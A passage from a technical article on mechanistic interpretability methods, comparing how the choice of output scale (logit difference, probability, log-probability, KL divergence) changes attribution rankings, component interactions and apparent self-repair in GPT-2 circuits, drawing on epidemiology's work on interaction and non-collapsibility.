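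score of part i = (x(i) − x₀(i)) × average of ∂y/∂x(i) along the path.

If y is smooth enough, the scores add up to y(x) − y(x₀), a property called completeness. A flat stretch at one end of the path no longer hides an effect, because the average includes gradients from the steep part.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in five steps, averages the gradients from the five runs and multiplies by the difference in activations. This makes KL usable because its gradient is zero only at the fifth blend, which is the clean prompt itself, and the other four give nonzero gradients.

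"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested circuits of GPT-2 small on six tasks, using logit difference for three and probability difference for the other three. It also ran EAP-IG with KL divergence on all six. When both methods used the task's own scale, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), both scored by probability difference. On agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer.

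On IOI, averaging did not fix the logit difference's poor results. Circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8. With KL, this shortfall did not appear. KL also did well on the category task, where its circuit of 2,000 connections matched the full model, while EAP's got only halfway there. But Hanna and colleagues advise caution about this result, because exact patching never did as well, and the KL circuit may have scored highly by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

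A method that finds a better circuit doesn't necessarily rank all the connections better. EAP-IG's scores had a linear correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, higher than EAP's. Over the full list of connections, however, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking tended to agree better only among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for the circuit. A researcher who uses EAP-IG to rank components should put little weight on the order below that.

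Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted runs, and EAP-IG beat this only on subject-verb agreement. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead move each component's own activation along a ten-step path. In their tests, plain attribution patching was accurate for most learned features in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, and the path largely corrected this. Their version takes more compute because components that feed into one another need separate runs.

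In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL, then corrupted the top-ranked heads and tracked how fast performance fell. A new method, which ranks heads using gradients from paraphrased prompts and needs no corrupted prompts to do so, did better than all three within the top ten heads on four of the six tasks they plotted. On those four tasks, EAP-IG did worse than the new method even when it used KL instead of the task's scale.

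### How a path separates probability from log-probability

At each point on the path, the gradient of probability is still p(r) times the gradient of log-probability. But p(r) changes along the path, so the probability scale gives more weight to the parts where the answer is likely.

Suppose the model can output only two tokens, and the logit difference rises from −6 to 2 along the path. Input token X causes the rise from −6 to −1 in the first half, and input token Y causes the rise from −1 to 2 in the second half.

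| Scale | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5 | 3 | X |
| Log-probability | 4.69 | 1.19 | X |
| Probability | 26.6 points | 61.2 points | Y |

X makes the answer about 100 times as probable, but the probability starts very low. Y contributes most of the increase in probability that makes it the likely answer. The two probability scales therefore rank X and Y differently, even for a single prompt and a single output token. This could not happen with gradients taken at one point.

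Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of scale matters in a trained model. OLMoE-1B-7B answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then ran Integrated Gradients from an all-zero reference on the logit, log-probability and probability of the generated tokens, and ranked the prompt tokens by their attribution scores.

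| Scales compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Probability and log-probability agree least, although their gradients point in the same direction everywhere. The derivation leaves only a few possible causes. One is that the path starts with all embeddings at zero, where the model has no information about the question. The eventual answer therefore usually starts out improbable, and early progress toward it raises log-probability but barely changes probability. Combining scores over the tokens of an answer would add to the disagreement, because the probability scale gives less weight to tokens the model was unsure of. The bare logit has a further cause of disagreement, because it also changes when the logits of all tokens shift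 together.

Numerical error probably also contributes to the low correlation. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. The choice of experts can change suddenly along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. On 60 of the questions, the scores for the logit differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. Fixing the choice of experts reduced the median error to 17%. Repeating the comparison of scales with the experts fixed, or on a model without experts, would show how much of the low correlation reflects a real difference between the scales.

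For comparison, Nguyen also excluded the model's own earlier output from receiving credit and ranked only the prompt tokens. This ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original. Changing the scale therefore reordered the prompt tokens at least as much as excluding the earlier output did.

These are rankings of input tokens, so the figures may not hold for heads or MLP layers. The effect of the path does apply to methods that average gradients over internal activations. Plain attribution patching has no path, so its scores under log-probability and probability would have a correlation of exactly 1 for a single prompt and output token.

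The best scale for path methods is also unsettled. Lerma and Lucas suggest probabilities for path methods, and logits for methods that use the gradient at one point, because that gradient can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite in image classifiers. Path methods did better with logits, while heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at one point, did better with probabilities.

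### The same choice in SHAP

SHAP is widely used to explain predictions, often from tabular data such as medical records. It gives each input feature a Shapley value, which is the change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. For a classifier, the output can be log-odds or probability.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared the two scales for a logistic regression with two independent features, simulating a million cases at each setting. The table gives the share of cases in which the scales disagreed when the average log-odds were 0.

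| Standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the log-odds | Opposite signs | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

When contributions are tiny, all cases lie on a nearly straight part of the probability curve, so the scales agree. Larger contributions reach the curved parts, where the scales can disagree. With average log-odds of 1, the values in the middle row rise to 10.71% and 5.53%.

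Shapley rankings on the log-odds and probability scales differ for a different reason than gradient rankings do. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on how far the feature is from its mean. On the probability scale, it also depends on how much uncertainty remains about the other feature. If both features add the same amount to the log-odds, they tie on that scale, but the more variable one ranks higher on the probability scale because learning its value removes more uncertainty.

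Averaged over all cases, the more variable feature ranked first on both scales. The ratio of its importance to the other feature's was 2.00 on one scale and 2.19 on the other in the middle setting, and 5.00 and 6.41 when the standard deviations were 5 and 1. An average ranking is unlikely to change when two features differ this much in importance. With more features the order can change, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) illustrates with summary plots of the same model on the two scales.

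Readers can't convert published Shapley values between log-odds and probability. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* reports log-odds because they are a linear function of the model's internal score, so the score's Shapley values convert directly. Shapley values for probability would need a new calculation. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* also uses log-odds and names the software setting that produces them, so readers know what its ranking of predictors measures.

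## Interaction between components depends on the scale

Patching scores a component while the rest of the model is in one particular state. If removing another component would change that score, the two components interact. Many claims about circuits are claims about interaction, for example that one head depends on another's output, or that a head makes up for the loss of another. Epidemiologists also ask whether two exposures that cause a disease interact, and they have known for decades that the answer can depend on the scale.

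### Additive and multiplicative interaction

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with the risk of lung cancer in a study from 1986.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Let p11 be the risk with both exposures, p10 the risk with smoking alone, p01 the risk with asbestos alone and p00 the risk with neither. The interaction contrast is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

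(p11 − p00) − [(p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00)] = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

Smoking alone adds 0.84 percentage points to the risk and asbestos alone adds 0.56, for a sum of 1.40. Exposure to both adds 4.39. The contrast is the difference, 2.99 points, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale.

On the multiplicative scale, which uses risk ratios, the interaction is negative instead of positive. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so without interaction on this scale the two together would multiply it by about 53. They actually multiply it by 40.9, which is 0.78 times that figure.

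A risk is a probability, so these measures each correspond to a scale for ranking components. The risk difference is an effect on probability, the log risk ratio is an effect on log-probability, and the log odds ratio is an effect on log-odds.

| Scale | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|
| Probability | +2.99 points |
| Log-probability | −0.25 |
| Log-odds | −0.22 |

Some studies report only ratios. Dividing the interaction contrast by p00 expresses it in risk ratios (RR), and epidemiologists call the result the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

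RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1.

RERI is the interaction contrast divided by the baseline risk, and for smoking and asbestos it is 27.2. It always has the same sign as the contrast, but its size also depends on the baseline risk. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, the risks with neither exposure, each exposure alone and both together are 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% for men and 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% for women. The contrast is 2 percentage points for both sexes, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women. Normalised patching effects have the same weakness, because a small divisor inflates them.

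Using odds ratios in place of risk ratios can make purely additive effects look like an interaction. Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, simulated exposures that each double the risk. If the baseline risk is 30%, either exposure alone raises it to 60%, and if the effects are exactly additive, both together raise it to 90%. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is then 0. But the odds ratios are 3.5, 3.5 and 21, and putting those into the RERI formula gives 15, because odds rise much faster than risk as the risk approaches 100%. The error is small when the baseline risk is low.

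Two causes can be free of interaction on the additive scale or on the multiplicative scale, but not on both. Without additive interaction, p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. Without multiplicative interaction, p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0,

so at least one of the causes has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting, since it only means that both causes matter. The proof applies equally to the probability of "Mary". Any two components that each affect it on their own must interact in probability, in log-probability or in both.

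### The dispute over biological interaction

Epidemiologists also wanted to know whether two causes act together in the body. *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes how many papers of the 1970s and 1980s tried to separate this biological question from the statistical question of whether a model needs a product term. Kenneth Rothman and others argued that the additive scale comes closest to answering the biological question.

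One advantage of the additive scale is that differences in risk correspond to numbers of people, so it can show that some people would fall ill with both exposures but not with either one alone. VanderWeele and Knol show that such people must exist if p11 is greater than p10 + p01, assuming only that there is no confounding. In the lung cancer data, the people who would fall ill with smoking alone or with asbestos alone make up at most 1.62% of the population, which is too few to account for the 4.50% risk with both exposures.

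But even this doesn't show that the exposures affect each other. In an example that VanderWeele and Knol take from Siemiatycki and Thomas, a cancer develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and the other raises the probability of the second stage to 5%. The risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second, and 0.10% with both, so the risk ratios multiply exactly. The additive interaction is positive and the data pass the test above, although each exposure affects only its own stage.

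In 1991, Thompson proposed rules of thumb based on such cases. Independent causes should give additive risks if a single event is enough to start the disease, and multiplicative risks if the disease needs several stages. VanderWeele and Knol object that nobody can infer the mechanism from the risks alone, whatever the scale, because additive risks could also come from a disease with several stages in which the exposures counteract each other.

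Attention heads have a similar two-stage structure. A head's contribution to the logit of "Mary" is roughly its attention weight on that name times the amount it writes per unit of attention. Suppose one earlier component raises the weight from 0.3 to 0.6, and another raises the amount from 2 to 4. The head adds 0.6 logits with neither component, 1.2 with either one and 2.4 with both. The interaction contrast is 0.6 logits, even though neither component changes what the other does.

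Interpretability researchers are better placed than epidemiologists to settle such cases. They can inspect the model to see which stage a component affects and run all four conditions on the same prompt, whereas nobody can observe the same person both with and without an exposure.

### Interactions that no change of scale removes

An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing change of scale makes it disappear. Such a change preserves the sign of every difference, which gives a simple rule for two causes.

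If one cause raises the outcome when a second cause is present and lowers it when the second is absent, its two effects have opposite signs on every increasing scale. No such scale can make them equal, so none removes the interaction. The same holds if the first cause has an effect in only one of the two conditions.

If each cause shifts the outcome in the same direction whether or not the other is present, a change of scale can always remove the interaction. The outcomes with both causes and with neither are then the two extremes, and the other two outcomes lie between them. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another can move the middle two until their average is halfway between the extremes, which makes the contrast zero. For example, the interaction between smoking and asbestos is positive in probability and negative in log-probability, so some scale between the two removes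 it.

VanderWeele and Knol call an interaction qualitative when an effect changes sign between conditions. In a breast cancer trial, for example, young patients with low progesterone receptor levels stayed free of disease more often without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. VanderWeele and Knol call an interaction pure when an effect exists in only one condition, as with a set of genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer only in smokers.

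### Two components that only add

In the two-token model, suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", regardless of what the other does. The table shows how much performance drops when one or both are ablated, for clean logit differences of 0 and 4. The "excess" is the joint drop minus the sum of the two separate drops.

| Scale | Clean 0: one | Both | Excess | Clean 4: one | Both | Excess |
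|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.381 | 0.482 | −0.280 | 0.101 | 0.482 | +0.280 |
| Log-probability | 1.434 | 3.325 | +0.457 | 0.109 | 0.675 | +0.457 |
| KL divergence | 0.434 | 1.325 | +0.457 | 0.073 | 0.603 | +0.457 |

Measured in probability from a clean value of 0, the first ablation costs 0.381 and the second only another 0.101. Each component seems to need the other, since it achieves little alone. From a clean value of 4, the first ablation costs 0.101 and the second another 0.381, so the components seem to back each other up. Only the starting point differs. (Because these costs count down from the intact model, the excess has the opposite sign to the interaction contrast.)

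Log-probability and KL divergence show apparent backup in both cases. For KL this doesn't depend on large effects. If the components change the logits by δ₁ and δ₂, the variance formula for small changes gives

½ Var(δ₁ + δ₂) − ½ Var(δ₁) − ½ Var(δ₂) = Cov(δ₁, δ₂).

KL grows roughly with the square of a small effect, so two weak components with identical effects that simply add have a joint KL twice the sum of their separate KLs. On most scales, apparent interaction becomes negligible relative to the effects as the effects get smaller. On KL it doesn't, which makes KL a poor scale for testing whether components interact.

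### Noising and denoising differ by an interaction term

Interaction also affects scores from patching one component at a time. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show this by treating a component and the rest of the model as two causes. Let Y11 be the output when both are in their clean state, Y00 the output when both are corrupted, Y10 the output when only the component is clean, and Y01 the output when only the rest is clean. Then

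denoising effect = Y10 − Y00,

noising effect = Y11 − Y01,

noising effect − denoising effect = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

The last line is the interaction contrast. In causal mediation analysis, the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect and the noising effect is the natural indirect effect. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that the pure indirect effect holds the exposure absent while the mediator changes, and the natural indirect effect holds it present.

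A positive interaction term means that the component matters more when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative term means that it matters less, as it would if another part of the model could perform the same function. The term therefore measures the difference Heimersheim and Nanda described between circuits in which C needs both of its inputs and circuits in which it needs only one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts and ranked the heads by each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt replaced a token with a similar one, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did. In GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. The next table shows some of the heads under the second corruption, with effects in logit difference and ranks in brackets.

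| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

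Head 9.9 has by far the largest effect when it alone is clean, but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run has almost no effect. The induction head 5.5 has little effect when it alone is clean but a large one when it alone is corrupted. It helps the model find the repeated name, and a corrupted prompt with three different names has none.

The noising and denoising rankings are therefore both incomplete. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising puts only one of them there. But the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and between 15 and 128 under noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction term as information about a head's role rather than trying to eliminate it.

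### What a change of scale adds to the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove where the interaction term comes from. Let z be the residual stream that the component writes to, and Ψ(z) the output that the rest of the computation produces from it. Going from corrupted to clean changes z by δ_M through the component and by δ_B through everything that bypasses it. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram, and

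interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction is zero if the output is a linear function of the residual stream in that region. It can be large only if both changes are large or the function bends sharply. This helps explain why a corrupted prompt that differs little from the clean one gave such similar rankings.

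The theorem holds for any smooth output, so it also covers changes of scale. For example, if Ψ is the logit difference, a researcher might instead report g(Ψ), where g could be the function that converts Ψ into a probability.

1. The first derivative of g(Ψ) is g′(Ψ) ∇Ψ, by the chain rule.
2. Differentiating again gives g′(Ψ) ∇²Ψ + g″(Ψ) ∇Ψ ∇Ψᵀ.
3. The interaction on the new scale is therefore the average over the parallelogram of

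g′(Ψ) × δ_Mᵀ ∇²Ψ δ_B + g″(Ψ) × (∇Ψ · δ_M) × (∇Ψ · δ_B).

The first term is the model's own curvature, weighted by the slope of the new scale. The second comes from the curvature of the scale and remains even if the model has no curvature. If the component always adds m to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds b, the interaction is m × b times the average of g″.

| Scale | g″ in the two-token model | Spurious interaction if m and b are positive |
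|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | None |
| Probability | p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) | Positive below 50%, negative above |
| Log-probability | −p(1 − p) | Always negative |

The factor b can make this term large even for a weak component, because b includes everything else that differs between the two prompts. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.56, the corrupted one is 0, and a component always adds 0.5 to the logit difference. Denoising the component raises the probability of "Mary" by 12.2 percentage points, while noising it lowers that probability by only 1.7. The component contributes equally in both runs, but a researcher could mistake the gap between 12.2 and 1.7 for evidence of strong backup.

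The spurious term can also outweigh a real interaction. In GPT-2 small, ablating head 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.214 on average, and ablating head 5.5 lowered it by 1.082. Ablating both lowered it by 0.503 less than the sum, because head 8.6 uses the signal from head 5.5. If these averages described a single prompt with only two possible next tokens and a clean logit difference of 3.56, the probability of the correct token would fall by 6.0 percentage points without head 8.6, 5.0 without head 5.5 and 11.8 without both. The joint loss would exceed the sum of the separate losses, 10.9 points, so on the probability scale two heads that work in series would look like substitutes.

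Vaidyanathan and colleagues report their IOI results in logit difference, so softmax saturation cannot have caused the interactions they found there. They do not compare scales, but saturation could well add to, hide or reverse those interactions if someone repeated the experiment using probability.

### The order of the heads is more robust than the size of the interaction

In the two-token model, an increasing change of scale cannot reorder signed effects on a single prompt, in either noising or denoising. The noising and denoising rankings for that prompt must therefore disagree in the same way whether effects are measured in logit difference, log-probability or probability.

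Saturation alone therefore cannot make the noising and denoising rankings disagree on such a prompt. If every component only added a fixed amount to the logit difference, both methods would rank the components from largest amount to smallest on every scale, however large the apparent interactions were.

Heads 9.9 and 5.5 show how useful this is. Taken separately, each of their interactions might be removable. But if the averages in the table described one prompt, no single increasing scale could remove both:

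1. Head 9.9 has a larger denoising effect than 5.5, and this remains true on every increasing scale.
2. Head 5.5 has a larger noising effect than 9.9, and this also remains true.
3. Removing both interactions would require each head's noising effect to equal its denoising effect, which contradicts the first two steps.

The order of heads is less certain when effects are averaged over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than its mean, so another scale could weight the prompts differently and change the order. Comparing the sorted outputs, as described earlier, would show which pairs of heads could switch places. Heads 9.9 and 5.5 probably would not, because their effects differ by 2.6 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, and the confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.2 or less for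 each effect.

The induction and previous-token heads act almost entirely through interactions with other components. The denoising effects of heads 6.9 and 4.11 average 0.001 and, judging by the confidence intervals, vary by only about 0.05 from prompt to prompt. An effect that is almost zero on nearly every prompt is almost zero on any of the usual scales, so these heads' dependence on the rest of the circuit is not an artefact of using logits.

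### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair occurs when ablating a component reduces a model's performance by less than the component seemed to contribute. In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a ceiling on the scale cannot explain this result.

The logit scale also gives a reason, which epidemiologists lack, to expect effects to add when components don't interact. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is the sum of what the components write to the residual stream, whereas a probability is not such a sum. If removing heads that contributed much of the logit difference barely changes it, then either another component's output or the normalisation must have changed.

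Considered alone, the interaction of head 9.9 might be removable by a change of scale. Restoring 9.9 has nine times the effect of corrupting it when both are measured in logit difference. That gap almost disappears on the probability ratio that Vig and colleagues used, where, with a clean logit difference of 3.56 and a corrupted one of 0, restoring 9.9 adds 12.1 and corrupting it subtracts 9.0. The two effects alone are therefore compatible with a description that includes backup or one that doesn't, and backup is credible because the logits have an additive structure.

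Measurements on the logit scale confirm that something compensates for the loss of the three name movers, but not that the eight backup name movers account for most of the compensation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effect of ablating each head changed after the three name movers were removed.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Change once they are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
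| 10.6 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.249 | about +1.52 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 resemble name movers, but they contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present. The largest change comes from 10.7, a negative name mover that slightly helps once the name movers are removed. Its change exceeds the combined change of the eight backup heads, which is 1.06. These figures come from separate measurements, so they need not sum to the total compensation, but they suggest that much of the repair comes from 10.7 no longer doing harm. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by inserting averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted activations from a corrupted prompt, so the two experiments may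 not have triggered the same response.

The changes in 10.7 and 11.2 are reversals of sign. In the two-token model, if the sign reverses on a prompt, it also reverses on that prompt under every increasing change of scale. The growth in 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 is weaker evidence in this respect, because both values are positive and a different scale could make them equal.

A result for whole groups of heads is also robust. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is ablated. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit. Each of these comparisons is between two outputs on the same prompt, so log-odds and probability would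 give the same order if the two names were the only possible tokens.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder kind of overlap in the greater-than task. They measured the mean logit of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The finding is more convincing because they used logits. GPT-2 small is already near the maximum on the probability difference that Hanna and colleagues used, so on that scale two layers whose effects on the logits merely add up could also look like backups.

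When a model is confident, components that look redundant in probability, log-probability or loss may well look that way because of saturation. Suppose a logit difference of 10 is the sum of ten components that each contribute 1.

| Scale | Ablate one | Ten times that | Ablate all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability | 0.008 points | 0.08 points | 50.0 points |
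| Log-probability | 0.00008 | 0.0008 | 0.693 |

In log-probability, the joint loss is almost 900 times the sum of the separate losses, even though none of the ten components responds when another is ablated. The model had a wide margin, and each ablation removed a tenth of it. A researcher who saw only the log-probability row might wrongly conclude that any one component can be spared because the others take over.

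Measuring the same ablations in logit difference distinguishes the two explanations, because redundancy that comes from the margin disappears on that scale. Publishing the outputs also helps. VanderWeele and Knol advise epidemiologists to report the risk in all four exposure groups, or at least to compare every group with the same reference, so that readers can compute interaction on either scale. For two components, the equivalent is to report the output with both intact, with each one ablated alone, and with both ablated. Researchers need to store these four values for each prompt, because readers can't convert an average logit difference into an average probability.

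Some of the self-repair that remains in logits may come from the LayerNorm rescaling that Rushing and Nanda measured. This rescaling is a real interaction on the logit scale, even though no other component has taken over the ablated head's function. Holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed during the ablation separates this effect from a response by other heads.

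## Non-collapsibility and averaging over prompts

A researcher can combine results from many prompts in two ways. They can compute a component's effect on each prompt and average these effects, or they can average the model's probabilities across prompts, once with the intervention and once without, and compute a pooled effect from the two averages. On the probability scale, both methods give the same number. On the log-odds scale they usually don't, and the pooled effect can be smaller than the effect on any individual prompt. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and epidemiologists know it mainly as a peculiarity of the odds ratio.

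### The standard example

Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, imagine a population of two groups of equal size. The table gives the risk of an outcome if everyone receives a treatment and if nobody does.

| | Risk with treatment | Risk without treatment | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
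| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Both groups together | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The treatment raises the odds by 167% in each group but by only 125% in the population. In a similar example from *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021), the odds ratio is 9 in each of two groups and 5.4 when the groups are combined.

Greenland and colleagues call a measure strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every group and overall. The risk difference meets this definition in the table. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, which only requires the overall value to be a weighted average of the group values. The weights must be positive, sum to 1 and depend only on the make-up of the population and its risks without treatment.

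The risk difference meets the looser definition too, with each group's share of the population as its weight, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The risk ratio needs other weights. If pᵢ is the risk in group i without treatment and qᵢ the risk with it, and the groups are equally large, then

Σ qᵢ / Σ pᵢ = Σ (pᵢ / Σ p) × (qᵢ / pᵢ).

The weight pᵢ / Σ p is group i's share of all the cases that would occur without treatment. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) shows this for groups of any size. In the table the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is 0.75 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 2.00 = 1.50.

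No such weights exist for the odds ratio, as the table shows. Any weighted average of 2.67 and 2.67 is 2.67, but the overall odds ratio is 2.25. Colnet and colleagues think the odds ratio seems paradoxical because its overall value can lie outside the range of the group values.

### A curve and its midpoint

The cause is easiest to see by asking what risk with treatment corresponds to each risk without it. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2024), in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions*, explain that everything depends on whether this function is a straight line. For a constant risk difference of 0.2 it is q = p + 0.2, and for a constant risk ratio of 1.5 it is q = 1.5p. Both are straight. For a constant odds ratio of 2.67 it is

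q = 2.67p / (1 + 1.67p),

which bends.

The two groups are points on this curve, at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). Pooling them gives the midpoint between them, (0.4, 0.6). But at an odds ratio of 2.67, the treatment would raise a person's risk from 0.4 to 0.64, which is the point (0.4, 0.64) on the curve. The pooled point lies below the curve and closer to the diagonal q = p, where the treatment has no effect. If the treatment lowers the risk, the curve bends the other way, and the pooled point again lies closer to the diagonal.

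Kenah (2023), in *Rothman diagrams*, generalizes this by showing that a measure with the same value in every group keeps that value after pooling if and only if all its contour lines are straight. Kenah also points out that when an effect is constant across groups, non-collapsibility can shrink it after pooling but never reverse its sign. If the treatment has no effect in any group, all the points lie on the diagonal, which is straight, so pooling cannot create an effect.

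The curvature is useful, however, because it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Phillippo and colleagues describe non-collapsibility as a necessary consequence of that constraint. A treatment can't add 0.2 to the risk of someone whose risk is already 0.9, but a constant odds ratio is possible at any baseline risk.

### Non-collapsibility without confounding

Confounding means that the treated and untreated groups differ in some way, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. People often suspect it when an effect changes after they split the data into subgroups. The standard example has no confounding, because the table compares the same population with and without the treatment. Both odds ratios are correct, 2.25 for the whole population and 2.67 within each subgroup.

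A comparison can also be confounded when the overall odds ratio matches the ratio in each group. Greenland and colleagues keep the treated population as it is but compare it with a separate untreated one, in which the low-risk group is one and a half times as large as the high-risk group. The untreated risk is now 0.36 instead of 0.40, and the overall odds ratio is 2.67, the same as in each group. This comparison is confounded because the true causal odds ratio in the treated population is still 2.25. Didelez and Stensrud explain in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures* that non-collapsibility, by contrast, is a mathematical property of the measure and would remain in a perfect randomised trial.

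Patching and ablation avoid confounding better than a randomised trial does, because the researcher runs every prompt both with and without the intervention. Confounding can still occur if the two averages cover different prompts. Suppose a researcher discards answers that a script can't parse, and the ablated model produces more of these on hard prompts. The ablated model's average then covers easier prompts than the intact model's, so the component looks less important than it is. The researcher can make the comparison fair by keeping only the prompts with a usable answer in both conditions, but the result then describes only those prompts.

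### Prompts in place of patients

The same algebra applies to prompts as to patients. Suppose there are two prompts, with baseline log-odds of +3 and −3 for the right answer, and ablating a component lowers the log-odds by exactly 1 on each.

1. The intact model gives the right answer probabilities of 95.3% and 4.7%, which average 50%. The pooled log-odds are 0.
2. After the ablation the log-odds are +2 and −4, and the probabilities are 88.1% and 1.8%. They average 44.9%.
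3. The log-odds of 44.9% are −0.20, so the pooled effect is −0.20.

If both prompts had started at 0, both probabilities would have fallen from 50% to 26.9%, and the pooled effect would have been −1.

van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023), in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, give the general formula for a constant shift. Let σ(x) be the probability whose log-odds are x, let L(p) be the log-odds of p, and let bᵢ be the baseline log-odds of prompt i. If the intervention adds β to the log-odds of every prompt, then

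pooled effect = L(average of σ(bᵢ + β)) − L(average of σ(bᵢ)).

The next table applies it to pairs of prompts that are increasingly far apart. In every row, the intact model's average probability is 50%.

| Baseline log-odds | Mean per-prompt effect on log-odds | Pooled effect on log-odds | Effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −23.1 points |
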